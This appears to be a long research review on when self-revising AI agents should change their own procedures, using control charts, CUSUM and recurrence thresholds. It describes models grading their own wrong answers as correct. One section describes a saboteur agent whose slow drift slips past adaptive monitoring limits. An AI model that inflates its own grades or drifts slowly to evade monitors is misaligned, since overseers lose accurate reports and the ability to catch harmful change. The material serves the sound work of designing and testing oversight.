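If chance is the cause, the five-attempt agents should score higher and vary less with either set of instructions. If bad specification is the cause, the extra information should help about equally however many attempts the agents get. A few runs per group would probably be enough to compare average scores. Comparing spread takes many more, about 66 per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled variance in the overall score. At the study's cost of about $25 per WebArena run, four groups of that size would cost roughly $20,000, mostly for the repeated attempts.

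### Loops that check the score

The Salesforce study's two main methods keep lessons without first testing whether they help. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies four methods that do test their changes. These methods improve systems that answer questions about long earlier conversations. In each round, an agent examines the wrong answers, changes how the system stores information, finds it or words its replies, and keeps the change if the score on a set of development questions goes up.

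The researchers ran each loop four times from the same starting point. For five versions of the loop, the standard deviation of each conversation's final score between runs was 1.3 to 3.3 points, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 points for the system before any revision. This is stronger evidence of added unpredictability than the Salesforce comparisons, because the spread grew several times over. But every conversation's score improved in every run, so the revisions only made the size of the improvement hard to predict.

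Results on new questions were less reassuring for two other methods. MemPro, which lets an agent rewrite the system's code and prompts, gained 16.2 points on the development questions but only 3.8 on new ones, with a standard deviation of 2.0. GEPA, which revises only the prompts, gained 5.7 points on the development questions and 0.2 on new ones, where some of its runs ended below the starting score.

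Fang and colleagues then looked for the causes. They took 117 questions that MemPro's initial systems had answered wrongly and replayed each one without changing anything. If the answer was still wrong, they gave the model the passages that contained the correct answer.

- 36 answers were right on replay, so those failures were chance.
- 40 were right once the model had the passages, so the memory system had failed to store, find or use them properly.
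- 40 were still wrong, which points to the answering model, the question or the grader.
- One question had no marked passages.

The agent that proposed revisions saw all of these as failures to repair, but only about a third were faults in the part it was trying to improve.

Chance also affected which revisions the loops kept. When the researchers re-evaluated an unchanged MemPro system, 8.7 percent of its results changed. For 22 of the 23 revisions that MemPro accepted, the change in score was within two standard deviations of this noise. Some of those revisions may still have helped, but a single evaluation couldn't show it. Of 98 apparent repairs in the later rounds, only 4 were wrong in all three evaluations of the old version and right in all three of the new one.

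The grader contributed little to this noise. Regrading the same MemPro answers changed 0.4 percent of the verdicts, while generating new answers from the same memory changed 7.5 percent. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. When Fang and colleagues had a different model grade MemPro's answers, one version's 2.7-point gain on new questions became a 0.15-point loss.

Wrong diagnoses wasted many of the other revisions. In EvolveMem, a method that adjusts search settings, 56 of 67 proposals did not target the stage where most of the traceable failures occurred. In EvolveMem and one similar loop, 17 of the 28 revisions that targeted the right stage raised the score, compared with 1 of the 42 that did not.

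But even a correct diagnosis of a real fault can lead to a harmful edit, because a change to a shared search setting or prompt affects every question. Both groups of revisions broke about 4 to 6 percent of the answers that had been right. As the loops ran out of easy repairs, this damage began to cancel the gains. EvolveMem's early revisions repaired 5.0 percent of one benchmark's questions and broke 2.4 percent, while its later ones repaired 2.9 percent and broke 3.3 percent.

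One of the team's trials comes close to testing the role of chance. They modified MemPro to discount results that changed on repetition and to narrow any edit that broke correct answers. The standard deviation of the gain on new questions fell from 2.0 to 0.3 points, but there were only four runs of the original and three of the modified version. In a second comparison, with five runs of each, the standard deviation fell from 1.4 to 0.8. These results suggest that chance-driven edits caused some of the spread, but the modified version also changed how the agent made its edits, so the trial can't show how much.

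### Overcorrecting on a handful of cases

A loop can also become unstable when chance plays little part in individual results. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) used a system called Pythia to write prompts that detect symptoms in doctors' notes. Pythia began with only the name of a symptom. In each of seven rounds, the model classified 200 notes, explained its errors, and rewrote the prompt to correct them. The researchers checked each prompt against clinicians' labels on another 200 notes.

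They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a prompt finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first round | F1, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long COVID brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

For brain fog, the share of true cases that the prompts found swung between 0 and 100 percent. In the third and sixth rounds they found none. Accuracy was still at least 95 percent, because nearly all the notes were about patients without brain fog.

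Cagan and colleagues describe a cycle in which the model tightened the prompt to avoid false alarms, missed real cases, loosened it again, and overshot. The model ran at temperature 0, so most errors would presumably have recurred if it had read the same notes with the same prompt. They were not random scatter, even though the cycle looks like moving the funnel by more than the full miss. The model more likely overshot because it drew broad rules from very few examples. Each set of 200 notes had only about six with brain fog, so one patient moved the detection rate by about 17 points.

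Chance did enter through which patients were in the sample, but we can't judge how much it contributed because the paper reports only one sequence of revisions per symptom. Cagan and colleagues argue that rarer symptoms caused worse instability. The swings in detection fit that claim, but the F1 scores fit it only partly, since shortness of breath was the most common symptom and its score fell much more than the score for chest pain. The choice of the last round as the endpoint also matters, because the prompt for shortness of breath scored 0.76 in the sixth round, its best result, and 0.41 in the seventh.

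The researchers tried to stop the swings with a second agent, which told the system to change direction whenever its score failed to improve. According to the Massachusetts General Hospital group's own summary, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), this made the swings worse. The paper instead reports that the swings became smaller on the notes the agent could see, but that the prompts fitted those notes too closely. The best brain-fog prompt scored 0.47 on those notes and zero on the other 200.

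Letting all seven rounds finish and then choosing the best prompt worked better. For every symptom, the chosen prompt came from the first round, so this method avoided the damage by discarding all later revisions.

### When the agent grades itself

The studies so far mostly judged success by an outside standard. In ordinary use, an agent often has to judge its own success, and its errors can lean consistently in one direction. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and had them grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 percent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41 percent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 percent.

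The researchers then tested an agent that writes database queries on 1,534 questions from the BIRD benchmark. For each question, the agent looked up four similar past cases, each labeled with the agent's earlier verdict. It answered 54.0 percent of the questions correctly with this memory and 52.4 percent without it.

A corrected version lowered the grade of a past case if there was concrete evidence against it, such as a query that crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90 percent of the cases these checks flagged were wrong. With only the grades changed, accuracy rose to 56.9 percent.

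Here a faulty grader clearly reduced the benefit of memory, since correcting the grades was the only difference between the two versions with memory. The agent with self-graded memory still did better than the agent with none. The experiment used only two task orders, and the agent with corrected grades scored 1.9 points higher than the self-graded one in one order and 3.9 points higher in the other. Two orders are enough to suggest that correcting the grades helps on average, but too few to show whether self-grading makes runs less predictable.

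Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that the errors compound. Let p be the share of trusted cases that are actually wrong, and e the agent's error rate. The agent trusts 76 percent of its wrong answers and 90 percent of its right ones, so

p = 0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)).

They also found that errors became more common as the retrieved cases got worse, roughly as e = 0.32 + 0.38p. Solving the two equations together gives p = 0.45, close to the 0.42 they observed. If bad memories had no effect on later answers, e would stay at 0.32 and p would be only 0.28.

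The close match is weaker evidence than it looks. With the agent's actual error rate of 46 percent, the first equation gives 0.42 whatever caused the errors. The figure of 0.32 is also a doubtful measure of the agent's error rate without bad memories, because the agent with no memory was wrong 47.6 percent of the time. Questions whose retrieved cases were all sound were probably easier. The researchers found the same trend within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, but difficulty can still vary a lot within a level. The gain from correcting the grades is better evidence that bad memories cause errors.

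Repeating a task does little to correct for a biased grader, because a wrong answer that looks right will usually look right again. Using other models as graders didn't solve the problem, because their errors tended to overlap with the original ones, even when three models' grades were averaged. The invoice agent would have the same problem if it counted an invoice as sent whenever the web form displayed a thank-you page. It could record a success for each of a hundred submissions, but only the billing company's records would show how many invoices had gone out.

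## How could a control chart decide when an agent may revise itself?

A control chart gives an agent a rule for when to leave its procedures alone. A program plots how often the agent fails, and the agent makes no lasting edits to its procedures while the points stay within limits calculated from the agent's earlier results. A point outside the limits signals that something may have changed.

### Building the chart

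*Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) divides control charting into four phases. First, you decide what to measure and check that the measurements are reliable. Second, you collect baseline results in time order, remove those affected by special causes, and calculate limits from the rest. Third, you compare each new result with the limits. Fourth, you review the limits regularly, because processes change. An agent must not edit itself while the baseline is being collected, because the results would then come from several different processes.

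For tasks that either succeed or fail, the usual chart plots the share of failures in each batch. The center line is the baseline failure rate p. With n tasks in a batch, the control limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far a batch's failure rate typically strays from the true rate by chance.

Mohammed gives 20 to 25 points as the usual minimum for calculating limits. Suppose the invoice agent sends 20 batches of 50 invoices, and 100 of the 1,000 fail. Then p is 0.1, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, and the upper limit is 22.7 percent. A batch gives a signal if it has at least 12 failures, since 12 is 24 percent of the batch and 11 is 22 percent.

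The lower limit is −2.7 percent. Charts of counts round negative limits to zero, as *SPC Charts for Rare Events* explains, so even a batch without failures can't signal an improvement here. Such a signal would require batches of at least 82 invoices.

If the agent still fails one time in ten, a batch has 12 or more failures about 0.3 percent of the time. The average run length is the average number of points before a signal, which equals 1 divided by the chance of a signal at each point. Here it is 311 batches, so a false alarm comes about once every 15,500 invoices. If the failure rate doubles to 20 percent, each batch has a 29 percent chance of a signal. The average wait is then 3.5 batches, or roughly 170 invoices, during which the agent has about 17 more failures than it would have had at the old rate.

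By comparison, waiting for two timeouts in a row led to an unjustified rule once every 110 invoices. The chart gives far fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

These figures assume the baseline rate is exact. With 1,000 invoices, the estimate could easily be 8.1 or 11.9 percent when the true rate is 10. If the estimate is 8.1 percent, ten failures are enough for a signal, and false alarms come every 41 batches on average. If it is 11.9 percent, a signal takes 13 failures, and the chance of detecting a doubling in any one batch falls from 29 to 19 percent. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that a chart generally needs an impractically large baseline to perform as well as if the true rate were known.

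### Detecting smaller changes

NCSS's *P Charts* describes this type of chart as poor at detecting small shifts and gradual trends. If the invoice agent's failure rate rises to 15 percent, the chart takes about 800 invoices on average to signal.

One remedy is to look for unusual patterns inside the limits. Mohammed lists four, in addition to a single point outside:

- eight points in a row on the same side of the center line
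- six points in a row that rise or fall
- two out of three points near the same limit
- fifteen points in a row close to the center line.

The last pattern means that the results vary too little. For an agent, it might mean that the grader isn't really checking.

Each extra rule adds false alarms. For the invoice agent, after a rise to 15 percent, the rule about eight points cuts the average wait for an alarm from 16 batches to 12. It also makes false alarms more frequent, from one every 311 batches to about one every 240. Analyse-it's *shewhart control chart rules* advises choosing the rules before looking at the chart. An agent that chose them afterwards could often find one that its latest results break.

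Two other charts combine evidence from many results. The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a running estimate that gives older results steadily less weight. If each new batch gets a weight of 0.2, the estimate varies only a third as much as single batches, so the upper limit falls from 22.7 to 14.2 percent. One batch with 24 percent failures would raise the estimate from 10 to 12.8 percent, which is still below the limit. A lasting rise to 20 percent would push the estimate past the limit after about three batches.

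The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart keeps a running score. You design it to detect the smallest change that matters, such as a doubling of the failure rate from 10 to 20 percent. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, while a success is only slightly less likely. The logarithms of these two ratios give a failure about six times the weight of a success. The invoice agent could therefore add 6 for each failure and subtract 1 for each success, never letting the score fall below zero. If the chart signals when the score reaches 55, its false alarm rate is about the same as the batch chart's.

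Average number of invoices before a signal:

| True failure rate | Batch chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 15,500 | 16,000 |
| 15% | 800 | 400 |
| 20% | 170 | 120 |
| 30% | 60 | 50 |

For measurements that follow a bell curve, a CUSUM chart takes about 10 points to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for an ordinary chart, according to JMP. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend using an ordinary chart together with one of the other two.

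Some agents already use a crude version of a CUSUM chart to decide which memories to keep. ExpeL adds a point to a rule when a model votes for it, subtracts one when a model votes against it, and deletes the rule at zero. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Steps into One* why giving both votes equal weight works badly. Suppose a rule used to give wrong answers 5 percent of the time and now does so 25 percent of the time. It still gains three points for every one it loses, so its score keeps rising. They calculate that it has at least an 89 percent chance of never being deleted. To detect this change, the score should weight a failure about seven times as heavily as a success.

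Researchers tested this by editing the facts behind memories that models used to answer questions. By the end, simple counters like ExpeL's had left about half of the 156 outdated memories in use, compared with 2 percent for a CUSUM chart with suitable weights. The test simplified the counters to one vote per checked answer, and the CUSUM chart needs a reliable way to check answers.

### Rare failures

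Batches don't work well for rare failures. Suppose the agent sends one in every 1,000 invoices to the wrong customer. A single error in a batch of 50 would put that batch above the upper limit, so about 5 percent of batches would give a false alarm, and the agent would be reacting to single failures again.

A G chart instead plots the number of tasks between failures. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* shows one for births in which the baby was short of oxygen. That chart would signal an improvement only after at least 518 deliveries in a row without such a case. A deterioration is harder to signal because it shortens the gaps, and no gap can fall below the lower limit, which is again zero.

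One solution is to count how many tasks pass before the agent has failed several times. Suppose the chart signals if the next five errors all fall within 950 invoices. At one error per 1,000 invoices, this happens only about 0.3 percent of the time. If errors become ten times as common, it happens 96 percent of the time, so the agent usually gets a signal at the fifth error, after about 500 invoices.

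### Why agents are hard to chart

An agent's failure rate can change because its tasks have changed. Suppose easy invoices fail 5 percent of the time and difficult ones 25 percent, and a quarter are difficult. The overall rate is 10 percent. If the difficult share rises to half, the overall rate rises to 15 percent, although the agent works as before. The program can allow for this by adding up the expected failures for the tasks in each batch. With 25 easy and 25 difficult invoices, it would expect 7.5 failures and signal at 15 failures instead of 12. The Scottish Arthroplasty Project, which Mohammed describes, similarly allows for differences in risk between patients in its CUSUM charts for about 300 surgeons who replace joints.

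Failures also come in clusters, because an overloaded server can make many tasks fail at once. Suppose the failure rate averages 10 percent but varies between batches with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.05 between tasks in the same batch. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for varying proportions, about 7 percent of batches have 12 or more failures, instead of 0.3 percent. If busy servers are a normal part of the work, these are false alarms. Setting the limits from the actual spread between batches would raise the upper limit to about 34 percent. This would prevent most of these false alarms but make real changes harder to detect.

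On the chart, a change in the grader can look like a change in the agent. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, found that their model judges were penalizing agents for using the monitoring system's own harmless tools. The judges faulted the use of those tools in 14 percent of a sample of their explanations. Clearer instructions reduced this to 0.17 percent. An agent that revised itself after the first set of scores would have been responding to a fault in the judges. Regrading a fixed set of saved runs with every batch would help detect changes in the grader.

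A check can also miss a failure by never running. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) describes a program that plays Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. One check confirmed that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then changed the game so that divers swam away. The submarine never reached one, so the check never ran, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. A chart of failed checks would have shown no failures. Across 20 Seaquest programs and many changes to the game, alarms based only on the rate of failed checks missed 61 percent of the failures. Also tracking the rate of passed checks reduced this to 15 percent.

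An agent with a separate chart for each of 30 tools would get at least one false alarm in about 9 percent of rounds, even if each chart worked as designed. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise ranking signals by importance when there are many charts. Wider limits would also help but would slow detection.

Each revision can make the baseline obsolete. The invoice agent needs 1,000 invoices for a baseline of 20 batches, so if it edited itself every 100 invoices, it would never finish a baseline. It could keep the old limits after an edit to check whether the new version does much worse. But if the edit had halved the failure rate to 5 percent, the rate could climb back to 10 percent without causing more signals than before the edit.

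Self-starting charts begin after a few results and update their limits after each new result that gives no signal. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that these charts depend heavily on the early estimates and on assumptions that can be impossible to verify.

### Limits that follow a learning agent

An agent that stores new facts can change its behavior after every task, even if nobody edits its procedures. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five such agents. Each used GPT-4o-mini and had its own store of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed over time. Each agent started with a different share of the answers and had to ask the others for the rest. At every step, each agent asked five questions of another agent chosen at random.

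Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20 percent accuracy on the changing questions, no better than guessing. Agents that saved new answers and gave more weight to recent ones did much better, but their behavior never settled.

The researchers charted this behavior rather than failures. They converted the agents' answers into numbers, measured how much the whole group differed between steps, and reduced these differences to one value per step. They then compared two sets of limits. Fixed limits, calculated from steps 100 to 300, set off repeated alarms as the agents kept up with changing facts. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps adjusted as the agents changed, and most points stayed within them.

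But limits that adapt to learning can also adapt to damage. Helm and colleagues made one agent a saboteur that, from step 400, gave a set phrase instead of real answers, eventually 75 percent of the time. When it reached that rate within 10 steps, the chart gave a clear signal. When it took 800 steps, the limits drifted along with the group and most points stayed inside them. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden attack, but in the slow one it sank gradually and stayed low. The researchers also ran each attack 100 times with a simple program in place of the language model, and the slow attack again caused fewer alarms than a faster one.

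A jump stands out only while the reference window still contains results from before it. Once all 200 reference steps come from after the jump, the chance of an alarm returns to its usual level. A CUSUM chart has the same weakness if its reference moves too. Helm and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that enough saboteurs acting slowly enough can shift the group by a limited amount with almost no extra alarms. They also conjecture that no monitor can both accept all genuine learning and detect every slow attack.

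A self-revising agent could drift in this way without a saboteur. Suppose a bad edit raises the invoice agent's failure rate from 10 to 13 percent. With fixed limits, each batch has a 2.4 percent chance of triggering a signal, so the chart takes 41 batches on average to detect the change. If the limits come from the latest 20 batches, the chart has only 20 batches to detect the change and will probably miss it. The baseline is then 13 percent, and the next bad edit would raise the failure rate from there.

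Keeping two charts therefore seems sensible. One would use recent results to detect sudden changes. The other would compare the agent with the last version that a person reviewed, using a fixed set of tasks whose correct answers don't change. Learning new facts shouldn't affect performance on those tasks much, so a slow decline would be harder to dismiss as a side effect of learning. The second chart would require extra runs and a way to keep the agent from memorizing the tasks.

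The simulation does not yet show a working control on self-revision. Its agents learned facts but did not edit their procedures, and no signal allowed or blocked anything. The method also placed each point using data from the whole simulation, including later steps, so it would need changes before it could monitor agents live.

### From a signal to an investigation

Even a good chart leaves considerable doubt about a single signal. Suppose the invoice agent's failure rate is double the baseline in one batch out of 100 and normal in the rest. Real changes would then account for slightly less than half the signals. If the agent edited itself after every signal, about half of its edits would be tampering, though it would tamper far less often than an agent that reacts to every failure.

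A safer procedure would use the signal to start an investigation:

1. The agent works with frozen procedures for at least 20 batches, and a program that it cannot edit calculates the limits.
2. While there is no signal, the agent may repair individual results, for example by resending an invoice. It makes no lasting edits in response to recent failures.
3. After a signal, the program regrades saved runs and checks whether the mix of tasks has changed.
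4. The agent replays the failed tasks, along with some that succeeded during the baseline, using the same procedures. If both now succeed at their usual rates, the signal was a false alarm or the cause has passed.
5. If the failures persist, the agent looks for something that changed when they began. On a CUSUM chart, a rough estimate of that time is when the score last left zero.
6. If it finds a cause, it may propose an edit, which must then pass a separate test.
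7. After accepting an edit, the program starts a new baseline and keeps the old limits as a temporary check.

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend a written plan for what to do after a signal, such as stopping the process or just watching it more closely. The invoice agent could stop sending invoices while it investigates, without making a lasting edit to itself.

Mohammed describes a patient who treated his home blood pressure readings in much the same way. When one was unusually high, he worried that the device was faulty and tested it on his wife, whose usual reading he knew. "I would not change what I do because of a single high reading," he said. If his pressure stayed above 130 for a week or so, he would probably call the doctor.

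A signal shouldn't be the only way to start a revision, though. The chart will rarely signal when an agent fails 40 percent of its tasks every week, or when a fault was already present during the baseline. Finding these problems takes replays or a regular review of the full record.

Engineers can also use a chart to limit automatic adjustments, so that a controller changes its settings only after a significant shift. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a similar method for factory machines. A monitoring agent compares performance with a baseline and acts only when the difference exceeds two standard deviations. It then looks for possible causes, such as a worn bearing or a faulty sensor, and separates problems that new control settings can fix from those that need maintenance.

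Two standard deviations is a loose limit, because ordinary variation in a single measurement that follows a bell curve exceeds it about once in 22 readings. A dead band works similarly, but its width is based on costs.

This kind of filter determines when the agent adjusts, but the result that triggers an adjustment is a poor guide to how large the adjustment should be. If the invoice agent's failure rate has doubled to 20 percent, the batches that cross the limit average 27 percent failures, because only unusually bad batches cross it. A correction based on one such batch alone would tend to be too large.

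### Has anyone built this?

Parts of the procedure exist, but no published system appears to combine them. Cao and colleagues come closest to testing the trigger for revision. In their study, AI agents wrote programs that then ran without the agents, and the researchers changed the environment to make the programs fail. Their monitor learned the usual ranges of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs of each program and raised an alarm when a run left those ranges. They also tried a simpler rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number.

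The table shows the share of failures each method missed, for programs written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. AppWorld is a set of simulated apps where programs couldn't check whether their work was correct.

| Setting | Program's own checks | Monitor from normal runs | Simple success rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% | 5% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55% | 18% | 9% |
| Simulated online service | 64% | 0% | 8% |
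| AppWorld | 89% | 61% | not available |

In the first three settings, the monitor gave false alarms in at most 3 percent of unchanged runs. But it also gave alarms in 52 to 69 percent of cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. The program needed no repair in those cases, which is another reason to investigate before editing.

Cao and colleagues then replayed ten-day deployments in which an alarm prompted the agent to repair its program. Without an alarm, failing Seaquest programs achieved 35 percent of their normal value. Alarms from the programs' own checks raised this to 46 percent, and alarms from the monitor raised it to 81 percent. This is good evidence that a timely alarm helps when something has really changed. The replays provide little evidence about avoiding unnecessary edits, because the environment changed in every replay and no agent revised its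 program after each chance failure.

Tayebati and colleagues built the system closest to a control chart for agents that write their own rules. After each turn, model judges score the agent's progress. The system flags a problem if ten scores pass without a meaningful gain while the best score is below 0.5, or if the score drops more than 0.15 below the best. Another measure must confirm the problem before the system records it as evidence for a lasting change. The agent then investigates and proposes a rule, which the system tests before keeping.

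These thresholds are fixed numbers rather than limits calculated from ordinary variation. Measuring drops from the best score can also cause false alarms when scores are noisy. If scores vary around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of ten is typically about 0.15 above the average, so around half of later scores would count as a drop. The second check should remove some of these false alarms, but the researchers did not report how many remained. Across 16 runs, agents still proposed 2,306 rules. Task results were slightly better with the system in every run, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The comparison was with agents that wrote no rules, so it can't show whether waiting for a trigger helped.

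Other systems use statistics only after the agent has proposed an edit. In *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025), the agent proposes changes every session once it has enough user ratings, then compares ratings from before and after each change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) tests each proposed edit by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. Under both methods, the agent may propose an edit without evidence that its performance has changed.

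JMP, NCSS and Analyse-it all sell software for drawing control charts, and SAS's *PCHART Statement* documents the batch chart used for the invoice agent. Their manuals explain the calculations and typical false-alarm rates, but that isn't evidence that charts make self-revising agents more reliable. A test would need to compare agents that may revise themselves after any failure with agents that must wait for a signal from the chart. A third group should make as many edits as the second but at random times, because waiting for a signal might help only by making edits less frequent.

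## How many times should a failure recur before an agent writes a rule?

A control chart needs hundreds of results before it becomes useful. Many developers use a simpler safeguard, a recurrence threshold. The agent logs every failure but cannot write a permanent rule until the same kind of failure has happened a set number of times, often three.

### Rules of three

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that loads several instruction files into every session, so a line in one of them can affect everything the agent does. The OpenClaw skill *self-improving-agent*, by a developer who goes by pskoett, has the agent log failures in separate files first. Each entry gets a key made up of an area and a symptom, such as "net.timeout". If a failure with the same key happens again, the agent adds one to the entry's count. Rereading an old entry doesn't count as a recurrence.

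When the count reaches three, the agent considers promoting the lesson, which means copying it into the permanent instructions as a short rule. Two sister skills by the same developer, *self-improvement* and *self-improvement-ci*, list the remaining conditions: the failures come from at least two different tasks and fall within 30 days. An earlier version of *self-improving-agent* told the agent to promote every pattern that met the conditions. pskoett now calls such patterns "candidate signals, not proof" and has the agent check the rule separately before promoting it.

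A stricter variant, *Strict Self-Improving Agent (Rule of 3)*, is on ClawHub, a site where people share OpenClaw skills. It forbids the agent from editing its permanent instructions during normal work. A new log entry qualifies for promotion only if it links to at least three earlier ones, so despite the name it takes four occurrences. A person then reviews the candidates once a week. The variant is looser in that it has no time limit and doesn't require different tasks, so four attempts to send the same invoice would qualify. Its list of best practices still includes the advice to "promote aggressively".

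ClawHub's *Self-Improving Agent*, another variant, sets no number. It tells the agent never to promote one-off incidents or transient outages, but the agent has to work out for itself whether an outage is transient.

### Counting votes instead of failures

Some systems add a rule early and vote on it afterwards. In ExpeL, by Zhao and colleagues, a model can add a rule after comparing one failed attempt with one successful attempt at the same task, even if the failure hasn't recurred. Each rule starts with a count of two, and ExpeL deletes it when the count falls to zero, so two downvotes can remove it. Some votes don't reflect a separate observation, since the model may downvote a rule just for duplicating another.

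*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACE that stores lessons as separate items in a "playbook" and can add an item after a single task. When the agent later uses the item, a model can mark it helpful or harmful, and a program counts both kinds of mark. An independent review of one version of the released code, titled *ACE*, reports that a high harmful count doesn't remove or hide an item, and that the counts only go into a summary for the model that adds new items.

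Usefulness counters at least record what happened after the agent had the rule. But if the model marked rules only by whether the task succeeded, a useless rule that the invoice agent consulted on every task would get about nine helpful marks for each harmful one.

OpenClaw also has a process for moving notes into long-term memory. According to cz's *OpenClaw Dreaming Guide 2026*, a note must score at least 0.8, and the agent must have recalled it at least three times and from at least three different queries. Recalls measure how often a note comes up, so a wrong note about a common task could pass easily.

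### Three occurrences out of how many?

If the invoice agent bans the billing tool after three chance timeouts instead of one, the ban comes after 30 invoices on average instead of 10. An agent that sends a few invoices a day would usually meet pskoett's other two conditions.

A count of three means little unless you also know how many tasks the agent did. If a type of failure has a steady rate of 1 percent, the chance that it occurs at least three times is 0.3 percent in 30 tasks and 58 percent in 300. A 30-day window doesn't solve this, because an agent that does one task a day will do 30 in that time, and an agent that does ten a day will do 300. The window also moves forward every day, so even the slower agent has a roughly 9 percent chance over a year of having three of these failures within some 30-day stretch.

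Without a time limit, any failure that keeps happening will eventually reach any threshold. Under the strict variant's threshold of four, a failure that occurs in 1 percent of tasks reaches it after 400 tasks on average.

Three failures in a row are much stronger evidence of a fault than three scattered ones. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a text game in which a familiar tool may have stopped working because a rule changed. An ideal player starts by giving this a 5 percent chance. One failure raises the chance to 21 percent, a second to 57 and a third to 87. Each failure multiplies the odds by about five, which fits a tool that normally fails one time in five and always fails after the rule changes.

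For the billing tool, which normally fails one time in ten, the same starting belief would rise to 34, 84 and 98 percent after one, two and three timeouts in a row. But a single success between timeouts would show that the tool still works. A working tool takes 1,110 invoices on average to produce three timeouts in a row by chance, but only 30 to produce three in total. If the log records only failures, the agent can't tell whether the timeouts were consecutive.

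### Calculating a threshold

An agent usually watches for many types of failure at once, and each one is another chance of a false promotion, meaning that a type reaches the threshold although its rate hasn't changed. Suppose there are m types, each with an ordinary rate p, and the agent does n tasks. If failures are independent and p is small, the chance that a given type occurs at least k times is close to

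P(k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!), where λ = np.

The expected number of false promotions is m × P(k). The threshold can be set at the smallest k that keeps this number at or below what you can tolerate.

The table applies this to an agent with 20 types of failure, each with a 0.5 percent rate, for an overall failure rate of about 10 percent. The last column allows 0.05 expected false promotions, so the chance of one or more is at most 5 percent.

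| Tasks | Expected false promotions with a threshold of three | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 300 | 3.8 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 17.5 | 13 |

Three is a good threshold for this agent over 30 tasks, but over 1,000 tasks it would lead the agent to write a rule for nearly every type of failure on the list.

The higher thresholds make the agent slower to react, a trade-off that control charts also have. If one type of failure rises tenfold to 5 percent of tasks, it takes an average of 140 tasks to occur seven times, compared with 60 to occur three times. If it only doubles to 1 percent, it has about a 3 percent chance of occurring at least seven times within 300 tasks.

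Common failures also need higher thresholds than rare ones. If one of the 20 types were the billing tool's timeout, which has a 10 percent rate, its threshold for 300 invoices would be around 46.

The calculation requires a baseline rate, which the agent can estimate from an earlier period if it logs successes as well as failures. The estimate will be rough for a new type of failure, because a type that has never occurred in 300 tasks could still have a true rate of about 1 percent. Another option is to set p to the highest rate the agent's owner will accept. Reaching the threshold would then be a reason to look for an improvement, whether or not anything had changed.

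### What counts as the same failure?

The count also depends on how the agent groups its failures. If it merges the 20 types into four groups of five, each group has a rate of 2.5 percent, and the chance that at least one category reaches three occurrences in 30 tasks rises from about 1 percent to 14 percent. The failures are the same, but the agent now counts unrelated ones as repeats of the same problem.

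Groups that are too narrow hide real patterns. Suppose a fault makes 5 percent of invoices fail, and the agent sends three invoices to each of 100 customers. The fault causes about 15 failures, but if each key includes the customer's name, the chance that at least one customer's key reaches three failures is only about 1 percent. pskoett tries to avoid this by keeping file names, versions and hostnames out of the keys. A key like "net.timeout" is too broad, because it could combine the billing tool's timeouts with those of an unrelated search service.

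Some systems group failures by how similar their descriptions are. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports 142 failures in a run of 500 tasks. A program converted each failure's description and diagnosis into numbers and treated two failures as related if their similarity was above 0.8. Of the 142 failures, 81 percent had at least one related failure later in the run, and 51 percent had at least five. This could mean that the agent kept making a few mistakes, or that a model described many different mistakes in similar words. The percentages also depend largely on the 0.8 cut-off.

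Asking a model to sort the failures isn't fully reliable either. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) covers 118 logged failures by AI agents that worked on a personal collection of documents and scripts. Two models independently sorted 117 of the failures into ten categories and agreed on 73 percent. They also judged whether each failure in a sample of 30 had recurred, and again agreed on 73 percent. Whenever they disagreed about recurrence, one model gave a definite answer and the other answered "unknown".

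Retries during a single outage can also raise the count. Requiring failures on two different tasks helps only a little, because two invoices could fail in the same outage. *BetaMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents in a changing environment, groups repeated queries from the same episode when it assesses whether failures are independent. The invoice agent could similarly count all timeouts within an hour as one occurrence.

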